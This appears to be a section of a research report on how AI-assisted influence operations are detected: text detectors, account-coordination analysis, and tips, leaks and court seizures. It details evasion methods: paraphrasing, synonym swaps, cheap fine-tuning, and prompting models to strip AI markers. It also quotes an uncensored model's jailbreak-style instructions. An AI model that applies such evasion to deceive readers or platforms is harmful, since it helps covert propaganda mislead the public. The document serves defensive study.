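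Trained detectors learn from examples instead. Developers train a small language model, often RoBERTa, on thousands of texts labeled "human" or "machine" until it can tell the two apart. This works well on texts similar to the examples but much less well on others.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the true positive rate. They also use AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

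### How well they do on short posts

In an early test, Yang and Menczer ran three detection tools on fox8, and two did poorly. Botometer, which checks more than 1,000 features of an account, missed nearly all the bots. GPTZero, a commercial text detector, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's classifier did better. When the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets, they could separate the bots from an equal number of human accounts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed bots and humans wrongly flagged).

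They then tried the same method on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it labelled 815 of them as bots. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". OpenAI later withdrew the classifier as unreliable.

Newer detectors are better, but mainly on the kind of text they were trained on. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, using each user's past messages as a guide. They trained detectors on the results, then tested the detectors on new users from the same collection and on the tweets from the fox8 study.

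| Detector | Type | AUC on imitated users | AUC on fox8 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Binoculars | Statistical | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Classifier using handcrafted linguistic features | Trained on the new data | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | Trained on the new data | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 | Trained on the new data | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The fox8 column may slightly understate how well the detectors performed, since Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written every tweet in the botnet. Still, fox8 is the only real bot network in the comparison, and on single tweets the statistical detectors did barely better than guessing.

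Text length strongly affects some detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the true positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 72% to 32% when the researchers cut texts to 50 words, with the false positive rate at 1%. The rate for Binoculars stayed about the same. The rate for RADAR, a trained detector, rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the short texts written by people.

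Light rewriting also makes AI text much harder to detect. When the same researchers replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the true positive rate of Binoculars dropped from 74% to 30%. Statistical detectors look for words that a model was likely to choose, and most synonyms are less likely. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) tested eight detectors on text that a model had simply paraphrased. At a false positive rate of 1%, six of the eight caught less than a third of it. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), the commercial tool Copyleaks scored 99.7% on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that test used only 49 samples, and the tool's scores also fell notably after paraphrasing.

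Changing the model may be the most worrying option, because it is cheap and doesn't change the text's meaning. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about 505,000 tweets on 11 contentious topics, such as abortion and the war in Ukraine. They used standard models from OpenAI and Meta, and versions they had fine-tuned (trained a little further) on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

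The standard models wrote tweets that were too long and had far too many emojis. On a scale where 1 means every generated tweet had more emojis than every human one, GPT-4o scored 0.92 before fine-tuning and 0.05 after. A detector trained on examples from the same model caught the standard models' tweets with up to 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply for the fine-tuned models, and Dawkins and colleagues found their tweets particularly hard to detect when the defender had no access to the model, as is normally the case. Human readers classified the fine-tuned models' tweets correctly 54% of the time.

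Even a fairly good detector would be hard to use on a whole platform. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts come from a campaign, and a detector catches 32% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, as Fast-DetectGPT did on 50-word texts. It would flag 32 posts from the campaign and 99 from other people, so about three-quarters of the flagged posts would be false positives.

Ordinary people also use ChatGPT to translate, to fix their grammar or because they find writing tedious, so correctly identifying a post as machine-written doesn't show whether its author is lying about who they are. Influence operations also publish text written by people. Recorded Future noted in 2024 that CopyCop had begun to get significant engagement from targeted, human-written articles, which even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged.

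### What proofreading removes

Operators increasingly ask the model itself to remove the marks of automated writing and sound organic, a trend that Anthropic reported in September 2026 among operators using Claude. The Russian-speaking operator in Bangui pushed Claude to drop its usual formatting so that the radio station's news would not read like AI. The People's Mojahedin network kept lists of banned words in the memory files that its AI agent consulted, so operators did not have to repeat the request.

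These instructions help operators avoid detection by readers and outside researchers, but they may look suspicious to an AI company that is looking for influence operations. An ordinary customer might also want text that doesn't sound like a chatbot, but a request to hide all signs that the author is Russian is harder to explain. Operators who run a model locally avoid this problem and can also fine-tune the model.

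Operators who proofread can remove most of these giveaways. A keyword filter removes refusals and stray instructions, a competent model corrects the translation errors, and find-and-replace removes the dashes. These fixes take little time and don't reduce the campaign's reach. Of the cases here, only fox8 clearly came to light through such a mistake, and the researchers who discovered it expected other operators to be more careful.

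Two giveaways are harder for operators to remove. One is false authority, because a real expert whose name a campaign borrows may notice. The other is the amount of text that a busy account produces. A detector that is nearly useless on one tweet may do better when its results are averaged over several hundred, provided that the model's writing still differs at all from a person's. Yang and Menczer cite theoretical work showing that the amount of text needed grows as models write more like people. An operator could therefore stay below that amount by posting less from each account, or raise it by switching to a better model.

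## Patterns that link accounts and websites to each other

An account can look ordinary on its own and still belong to a campaign. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Twitter user names. Changing a name is not suspicious by itself, but a group of accounts that pass the same names around probably isn't doing so by chance. The researchers found 7,879 accounts that had shared names with others. Six of them rotated through seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be collecting political donations from both sides.

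Operators can't remove this kind of evidence by proofreading, because it appears only when someone compares accounts. Investigators usually use software to compare them, and most of these programs work similarly.

### From posts to clusters

Analysts using this method assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so surprising similarity suggests coordination. They first choose a trace, a recorded behaviour that members of a coordinated group would probably share. It might be content (links, hashtags, images), timing or identity (names, profile pictures, creation dates). *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) uses traces such as retweeting the same tweets, retweeting the same people very quickly and posting identical sequences of hashtags.

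This example uses the links that each of four accounts posted in a week. N is a story in a national newspaper; p, q and r are articles on obscure websites; and f and g are football reports.

| Account | Links posted |
|---|---|
| A | N, p, q, r |
| B | p, q, r |
| C | N, q, r |
| D | N, f, g |

The next step is to compute how similar each pair of accounts is. A simple measure, the Jaccard coefficient, is the number of links that both accounts posted divided by the number that at least one of them posted.

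| Pair | Posted by both | Posted by at least one | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| C and D | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| B and D | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |

The analyst then sets a threshold, say 0.6, and connects the pairs above it. The score for B and C is below the threshold, but both connect to A, so the program puts all three in one cluster and leaves D out. Finally, someone has to read the posts and decide whether A, B and C are running a campaign or are three colleagues who like the same blogs. Pacheco and colleagues recommend this manual check because the algorithm's output does not show whether a group is malicious, or even automated. Their own clusters contained both likely bots and people.

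In this simple version, two strangers who each posted only the newspaper story would have a similarity of 1, a perfect match. To avoid this, analysts exclude accounts with little activity and give popular items less weight. A common weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those that posted the item. If 5,000 of 10,000 accounts posted N and only three posted q, N has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7, and q has a weight of about 8.1.

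Researchers set the thresholds for linking accounts by judgement. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) connects accounts whose tweets have five or more hashtags in the same order. As a check, it also connects accounts whose posting times have a similarity above 0.99, a cutoff it describes as arbitrary. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) removes weak connections and poorly connected accounts to avoid flagging genuine users, which presumably means it misses some coordinated accounts.

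Analysts can also follow links from one platform to another, as in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), or compare items such as hashtags instead of accounts. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions that researchers found suspicious clusters in networks of hashtags and stock-market tags and later traced the clusters to manipulation.

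### LKM's websites and the Malaysian accounts

Websites also leave traces through their domain registration and hosting. Anthropic found that LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, hosted them all together and registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other accounts promoted the articles, and most of those accounts were created in June and July 2025, around the time the sites appeared.

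On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. The timing alone would prove little, because real newspapers also run the same agency story at the same moment. But dozens of these supposedly independent local newsrooms also used the same host and were set up on the same day, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

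Publishing the articles simultaneously was an avoidable mistake, because nothing about the story required the sites to run it at the same time. Sharing hosting saved LKM work, and spreading the domain registrations over two years would have meant waiting two years for the full network. The shared hosting and closely spaced registrations are therefore operating traces, though a patient client with a large budget might accept the extra work and the wait to avoid them.

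Unlike any outsider, Anthropic could see a single Claude account producing material for all the sites. It found that account through a wider investigation into influence operations in the region. It is therefore unclear how much someone without access to the prompts could have established from the hosting and the timing.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that targeted Malaysian voters, tried to hide the links between its roughly one thousand X accounts. Its platform regularly renewed their cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning browser) and IP addresses, which X could use to tell that one company ran them all. The platform also let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

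Fresh cookies and IP addresses help hide that accounts share an owner, but not that they share a target, because accounts that exist to inflate one politician's numbers have to view that politician's posts. However, the prime minister's genuine followers also view his posts, so X would need another sign to tell the two groups apart. Anthropic found the operation through its own detections, so it is unclear whether X would have noticed the accounts on its own.

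### Two networks that Clemson University found

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to support Republican candidates in American elections. The accounts had published more than 130,000 posts since January 2024, all of them replies to other people. That is about 190 posts per account over eight months, which many real enthusiasts would exceed in a week or two, but together the accounts posted more than 1,000 replies on some days.

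The text varied because the model wrote each reply to fit the post above it. The accounts also replied to posts about football, hockey and baseball, which Linvill and Warren interpret as camouflage. But none of the accounts ever started a conversation or answered replies, and they had 24 followers on average, most of them apparently fake. They also changed subject together. In May 2024 they attacked three Democratic senators over a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics, and in two Republican primaries they all backed the same candidate.

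Linvill and Warren do not explain how they first noticed the network, but leaked prompts could have given them an easy starting point. One account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June 2024 the operators switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, and Dolphin's name often appeared in posts. Some posts also included parts of Dolphin's standard instructions, which promise the model a $2,000 tip each time it obeys and threaten to kill a kitten each time it refuses.

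The operators could have filtered out the leaks, as CopyCop could have. But they could not have supported a candidate without mentioning the candidate, and their accounts had hardly any real followers, so they got views by replying to strangers. The shared targets and constant replies were therefore unavoidable traces of the operation, but they were weak evidence, because many real people also argue under politicians' posts in an election year.

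Darren Linvill's team also spotted the first 37 accounts of "PRISONBREAK", a network that called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated the network and found more than 50 accounts (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025, *We Say You Want a Revolution*). The original 37 posted during the same hours, used the web version of X instead of the more common phone app, posted identical strings of hashtags, and had stolen or anonymous profile pictures. All 37 were created in 2023, but almost none posted before January 2025.

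Each of these traits is weak evidence on its own. Many people use X in a browser at work, and Iranians who criticise their government have good reasons to hide their faces. The combination is much more persuasive. If each of five traits appeared in one account in ten, and the traits were unrelated, only one account in 100,000 would have all five. In practice the share would be higher because some of the traits go together. For example, a person who posts from an office computer probably also posts during office hours.

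Fittarelli and colleagues then found that about half of the accounts had registered with email addresses at the same unusual domain. The operators could easily have avoided both this and the identical hashtags. It is harder to tell whether the long silence was a mistake. The operators may have created the accounts early on purpose, because older accounts look more trustworthy, but nearly two years without an original post gave the whole group a distinctive history.

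The timing of a single post was the most revealing trace. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between about 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. local time. At 12:05 p.m., a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of the bombing, which several international news outlets took for real footage. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the operators probably knew about the strike in advance, though they accept that a professional team could conceivably have made the video at short notice. They consider an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with it the most likely operator, but could not attribute the network conclusively.

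The trace came from the speed that the operators wanted. A slower release would have looked less suspicious, but real footage was already appearing by then, and a fake video would have had to compete with it.

Fittarelli and colleagues also connected the network, with medium confidence, to an account called @TelAviv_Tehran. The account had posted its own AI-generated video of the burning prison four minutes after the first one, and 70 accounts that appeared to sell engagement had shared posts from both the network and @TelAviv_Tehran. The shared posts are weaker evidence than the video, because two unrelated customers of the same seller would produce the same overlap.

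### What the platform can see

X hides most of each email address from the public, so Fittarelli and colleagues could not identify the domain that the PRISONBREAK accounts shared. X itself has the full addresses. A platform can run the same algorithm on sign-up and connection data, with IP addresses or email domains in place of links p, q and r. The same caution about popular items applies. Thousands of strangers may share the IP address of a university or a mobile network, so a shared address of that kind is very weak evidence that two accounts are linked.

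X also publishes some of this information in labels on account profiles, which show the country or region where an account appears to be based and how its owner connects. A label is most useful when it contradicts the owner's claims, as it did for "Ervin B. Hoskins", the Iranian persona who posed as an American freelancer.

A location label is much less useful when an account claims no location. Emigrants and travellers can have unexpected labels for innocent reasons, and a VPN can make a label wrong. For PRISONBREAK, a foreign location would have proved little, since many opponents of the Iranian government live abroad and many Iranians at home use VPNs to evade censorship. A label also describes only one account. To find a network, an investigator would have to notice that many accounts with the same story shared an unexpected location.

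A platform may see far more of a network than an outsider can. X said that its safety team had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had attacked American data centres in posts, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Linvill looked for the posts and found at least 59 accounts, which had published 90 posts over a few days in January. Both counts could be right, because X can group accounts by data that Linvill cannot see, but for the same reason he cannot check the figure of 200,000.

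### Coincidence

Genuine users often converge on the same behaviour without any plan, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out, and they can do so quickly. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. About one in ten forwards happened within roughly two minutes of the original post.

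Investigators therefore need to know how much similarity to expect by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, treat this as a statistical test. When two accounts have acted on the same item, for example by replying to the same post, the researchers measure the average time between their actions. They then redraw the times at random 100 times and count how often chance produces an interval at least as short. This gives a p-value, which is small when chance is a poor explanation. Each pair of accounts then gets the score

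Y = −ln p − 1

which averages zero for accounts that act independently.

Suppose that k coordinated accounts hide among n accounts in total, and that pairs within the group have an average score of μ. Iannucci and colleagues show that practical tests can tell that a group exists once μ exceeds the smaller of these two values:

√n / (k − 1)  and  √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

For 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, μ has to reach about 1.0. The typical p-value within the group is then about 0.13, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. For 400 coordinated accounts, μ only has to reach about 0.09, with a typical p-value of 0.34. A group four times as large can therefore be detected from much weaker coordination. Below a lower value of μ, about 0.3 for the group of 100, no test is reliable, however much computing power the investigator has. These limits assume that the scores are independent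 and that every pair has an item in common, which is never quite true of real data.

The researchers tested their method on 26 known operations and seven kinds of activity. Their best result came from accounts that reposted the same posts, with a median F1 score of 0.62. The best earlier method reached 0.39, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the new method was given the size of the group in advance. Where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, the median F1 was at most 0.04.

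More worryingly for investigators, the software found dense clusters nearly everywhere. Under one definition of chance, the theory ruled out detection in ten cases. The software still found a cluster significantly denser than chance in all ten, but only one matched the real campaign better than a random selection would have. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to look more closely, but poor evidence of a campaign by itself. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), which Iannucci and colleagues cite, tested earlier claims that several states had coordinated their operations. It found no statistical evidence of such coordination once the analysis included ordinary users for comparison.

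In theory, combining M independent kinds of activity with equally strong signals lowers every limit by a factor of √M, so a group that leaves too little evidence in its hashtags or its links alone might be detectable from both together. But in the 26 operations, the average pair of accounts had items in common in only 1.34 of the seven kinds of activity, and the gains were smaller than the theory predicts.

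The simplest definitions of chance, which ignored people's daily routines, recovered the known operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is partly because platforms label only the accounts they catch, so operations that blend in with ordinary activity may be missing from the data. The way the dataset's creators chose the ordinary accounts could also explain the result.

### False alarms on a large platform

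As with single posts, even a good detector of false accounts can flag more genuine accounts than false ones when campaigns are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are false. A detector that catches 90% of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would flag 900 false accounts and 9,990 genuine ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 1,000 | 900 |
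| Genuine | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts, or about 8%, are fake. Reviewing every flagged account for ten minutes would take 1,815 hours, nearly a year of full-time work for one person. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 genuine accounts.

A good lead makes the detector's alarms more reliable. If a tip narrows the search to 5,000 accounts, 500 of them false, the same detector correctly flags 450 accounts and wrongly flags 45. This is partly why investigators tend to start from a suspicious account and work outwards, as the Citizen Lab did with the 37 accounts from Clemson. A campaign that nobody has a reason to examine is therefore much less likely to be caught than the detector's 90% detection rate suggests.

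Looking for groups instead of individual accounts should also reduce false alarms, as long as the errors are independent of each other. But they are often correlated, because supporters of the same cause read the same sources and repeat the same phrases.

### When every account writes its own posts

Older detection methods mostly look for copies, and language models make copying unnecessary. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this case by adding invented campaigns to their real Telegram data, without publishing anything on Telegram. In most of the tests, ten false channels each had ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, along with up to four posts that promoted a fictional story. An open-weight model wrote all the posts. The researchers knew which channels were false, which is almost never the case on a real platform.

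A detector that looked for identical text separated the campaign perfectly from the genuine channels when all the false channels posted the same words, but it did no better than guessing when each wrote its own version. Detectors based on simultaneous posting and shared links failed in the same way when those patterns were absent.

Comparing meanings worked much better. The researchers used a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian. With four campaign posts per channel per day, this method achieved an AUC of 1.00 in every test, even when half the channels wrote in Russian. Rewording alone therefore doesn't hide a busy campaign from an investigator who compares posts by meaning.

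Quieter campaigns were harder to detect. When each channel promoted a vague rumour only once a day, the AUC was still 0.94, or 0.87 when each channel also told the story in its own voice. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one false channel on average in the first case and usually none in the second, because the genuine channels at the top of the list resembled each other even more than the false ones did.

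The analyst could lower the threshold to catch more false channels, but to catch eight of the ten in the hardest test, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the genuine ones, or roughly 30 channels. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a platform that used such a detector without human review would mostly punish people for relaying the same news agencies. False channels made up about 5% of this test, a far larger share than on a real platform, where the same error rates would mean that even more of the flagged channels were genuine.

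The problem could get worse as ordinary users write more with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram run by AI agents, every detector failed. Innocent channels in the simulation were typically about 40 times as similar to each other as those on the real Telegram. Real people who use chatbots will probably remain more varied than agents that all run on one model, but campaigns may stand out less from the channels around them.

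When accounts write differently and act at different times, investigators lose the evidence that is easiest to find and to explain to a sceptical public. The remaining evidence is mostly that the accounts discuss the same subject, which genuine supporters also do. Platforms lose less than outside researchers because they can still see where an account registered and how its owner connects. *Beyond Content* (2026) classifies each account from its own public history instead of looking for links between accounts.

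An operator who stays quiet also gives up much of the campaign's output. In the Telegram test, the quiet campaigns published ten promotional posts a day across all their channels, compared with 40 for the busy ones. The protection may not last, either. The test covered only two weeks, and an investigator who watched the same channels for two months would have about four times as many posts to compare.

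## Tips, leaks and court seizures

Even a campaign that leaves few traces online usually has employees, suppliers and clients. Any of them may talk or leak a document, and a court can order a company to hand over its records. Investigators can then learn of the campaign without finding any trace in its posts.

### Two tips to Anthropic

The tip that led Anthropic to the Central African radio operation began with two invoices. They were for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude in April and May 2026, at a little over €20 each, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The billing address was a building of tourist apartments in central Madrid. All Eyes on Wagner does not explain how it got the invoices, but two email addresses on them led it to Artur Tevosyan, the local coordinator of the Russian influence network Politology.

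All Eyes on Wagner told both companies. OpenAI found and suspended a group of ChatGPT accounts used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner notes that such simple requests would not immediately trigger any safeguard. Translators and embassy staff make the same requests, so OpenAI could hardly have identified these accounts without knowing who was paying for them.

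Anthropic found requests that were much more incriminating. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user also had Claude score staff articles to help decide whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the user kept the weighting but gave it a neutral label. The user also forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. To provoke action by the security forces, the user asked Claude to name real people as militants, but Claude refused.

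The Wagner Group created the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast daily and local outlets carried its content. Anthropic has not said when the user started using Claude or why its own systems did not flag the user's requests.

Tevosyan made some avoidable mistakes. One of the email addresses contained "nerimbaud", part of a pseudonym he had used in a Russian ultranationalist publication. One invoice was in the name of David Denis, who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui and whom outlets affiliated with Politology had attacked since March 2026. All Eyes on Wagner suspects that Tevosyan found this funny. He could easily have used a new address and a random name. The payment record was harder to avoid, because he had to pay for the subscription somehow.

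The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its service after earlier enforcement. Anthropic investigated and found the account behind the batches of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The tweets were public, but only OpenAI knew that it had acted against the same people before for similar activity.

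Neither company has said how long the Kenyan operation had been running, and Anthropic still does not know the operator's identity. Tips like this make it harder for a banned operator to move to a competitor, but they don't help if the operator moves to an open-weight model.

### Payments that readers cannot see

All Eyes on Wagner already knew a lot about Tevosyan's employer when it found the invoices. An anonymous source had sent 76 internal documents, 1,431 pages in Russian, to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African news outlet. Reporters from several organisations compared them with public sources and earlier investigations, consulted European security sources and concluded that the documents were genuine. Peruchon and Layan (2026) report in *Propaganda Machine* that the network, which its staff call "the Company", had 98 operatives by May 2024. The reporters identified more than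 60 of them. The leaked documents included staff lists, invoices and airline tickets, according to IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026).

The most useful documents may be the financial records. The Company often spent more than $300,000 a month on placing articles, and paid up to $600 for coverage in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. When a real journalist writes a paid article for a real newspaper, investigators have no fake account, machine-written text or shared server to find. Readers can't see the payment that makes the article part of a covert campaign.

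Some publishers later admitted taking money to run the material but said they hadn't known it came from the Russian state, according to the newsletter Africa Confidential. Some also removed the articles after reporters alerted them.

Local staff can expose a campaign too. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, wrote articles for the Russians at $50 each, and three of them earned him more than his usual monthly salary. His employers began to suspect he was a mole and threatened his life, so he fled the country by canoe. He then described the cash payments, intermediaries and intimidation to reporters, who published his account in November 2024 in Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. Politology could have avoided mistreating him, but it still needed local staff, because a Russian in Bangui cannot easily pass as a Central African reporter.

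Investigators can also compare leaked papers with later cases, though a match may prove little. The analyst Lautman reports that the operators of Dark Clark, the Russian campaign in Latin America, claimed credit for activities previously linked to Politology. One was a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation ran both operations. Dark Clark's operators were known to take credit for other people's work, so their claims are only weak evidence that the two are connected.

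### Contractors' own files

Contractors have to win clients, so they have a reason to describe their work in writing. The Social Design Agency, the Russian firm behind Doppelgänger, made a promotional video in which its head, Ilya Gambashidze, wears a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks. The video was among thousands of internal files that German and Estonian news organisations obtained in 2024. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that their anonymous source said the agency had been hacked.

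The campaign was already known when the files leaked, because the United States had imposed sanctions on the firm in March 2024. The leak showed how the firm worked and what its client wanted. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a project aimed at Germany and France with quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. In another document, the campaign counted as a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany polled at 20%. A register listed 73 fabricated items. An FBI affidavit cited some of the same papers, including Gambashidze's notes on at least 20 meetings of the Russian presidential administration since April 2022.

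The firm's claims about its output deserve less trust. It reported 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day, while its records list eight "commentators" and one bot farm operator. Software could produce that many comments, but the firm was also trying to impress a client. Peruchon and Layan found the same problem in the Politology papers, which take credit for other organisations' achievements and gloss over failures.

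The documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, revealed a contractor that the public knew much less about. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Chinese. Goldstein at first took the files for spam, he recalled in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. An employee unhappy with wages and working conditions had apparently leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

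GoLaxy publicly advertised that it collected data and analysed public sentiment. In the documents, it claimed to have identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while trying to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. It said it then pushed messages that played down the dissent. In December 2023, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwan before the presidential election. It also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress.

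How much of this involved AI is disputed. Goldstein and his Vanderbilt colleague Brett Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational", and they published the papers in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could examine them. The New York Times, however, found it unclear whether GoLaxy had used its "Smart Propaganda System" to generate and distribute propaganda automatically, or whether the technology could do everything the company promised. Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. They are good evidence that GoLaxy ran or planned influence campaigns, but much weaker evidence that large numbers of AI personas were active in 2025.

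GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the newspaper's information false. But after reporters contacted the company, it started removing references to its national security work from its website. Former American officials told the newspaper that US spy agencies already had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence. The government therefore knew at least part of the story before the leak made it public.

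### A second leak from the same firm

The Social Design Agency kept operating after it was exposed. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) reported in November 2024 that Doppelgänger content was still available on X, despite complaints to the platform and a review under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

The firm and its client tried to improve their security. Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the presidential administration, demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings. By June 2025 staff were discussing physically disconnecting the webcams and microphones in office laptops and switching to Russian-made VPNs. They used pseudonyms such as "Bruce Lee" and "Immanuel Kant" in a workplace chat.

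These precautions are public knowledge because reporters obtained another set of files. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) identifies Zakharova as the person behind the alias "Kristin Kiler", which was possible because the leak included a spreadsheet that matched pseudonyms with real names. Keeping the spreadsheet where someone could steal it with the chats was an avoidable mistake. The project reports were harder to avoid, because officials who control a budget want to know what they are paying for.

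The second leak also covered operations that analysis of accounts could not have fully explained. One report described how six operatives left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris in September 2025, and it listed the resulting press coverage as a measure of success. The vandalism was already public, and a Serbian court had convicted three men, but the files showed the internal planning and linked the vandalism to the firm's propaganda work.

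Other files contained plans for 2026, including AI-related projects for Germany and France. They also included a screenshot of a website called the World Center for Strategic Studies, registered on 30 March 2026. Laine and colleagues published their findings on 27 May, eight weeks later. A leak from inside an organisation can therefore expose a project before it attracts an audience, though this depends on someone leaking at the right time.

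### The Meliorator bot farm

In July 2024 the US government announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm built with software called Meliorator. The FBI learned of it from an unnamed American government agency, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*. Court orders then helped the FBI examine the operation and seize part of its infrastructure.

The Meliorator software used AI to create fictitious people. Its operators managed these personas through a control panel called "Brigadir" and spread posts with a tool called "Taras", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Russian state-sponsored media organization leverages AI-enhanced Meliorator software*. One persona, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin claiming that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were gifts from Russian forces.

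Each false account on X needed an email address, so the operators bought two internet domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, from an American provider and used them to run private email servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* describes the two court actions that followed, a search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of both domains. The government argued that Russian intelligence had violated sanctions law by using the domains, and that the payments for them had broken money-laundering laws.

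X had already suspended many of the accounts before the government acted, and it then suspended the rest. The investigation also identified who was responsible, which the fake accounts' posts could not have shown. A deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT had organised the software's development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had led a group that used it.

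Buying the domains in the United States was largely an avoidable mistake. The operators could have chosen a foreign provider and a domain ending that American courts do not control, though X might have been more suspicious of addresses at an obscure foreign domain. Those choices would have made the seizure harder, but they would not have stopped the original tip, whose source remains secret.

### How long the campaigns had run

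Tips and leaks often arrive late. The table gives the earliest dated activity in each case and the date of the disclosure. It leaves out the Kenyan operation, which has no published start date.

| Case | Source of the information | Earliest dated activity | Disclosure | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | All Eyes on Wagner | 2017, when Wagner created the station | July 2026 | 9 years |
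| GoLaxy | Apparently an unhappy employee | 2020 | Summer 2025 | 5 years |
| Politology papers | Anonymous source | August 2023 | February 2026 | 2½ years |
| Social Design Agency, first leak | Source who said the firm had been hacked | April 2022 | September 2024 | 2½ years |
| Meliorator | Unnamed US agency | April 2022, when the operators began buying infrastructure | July 2024 | 2¼ years |

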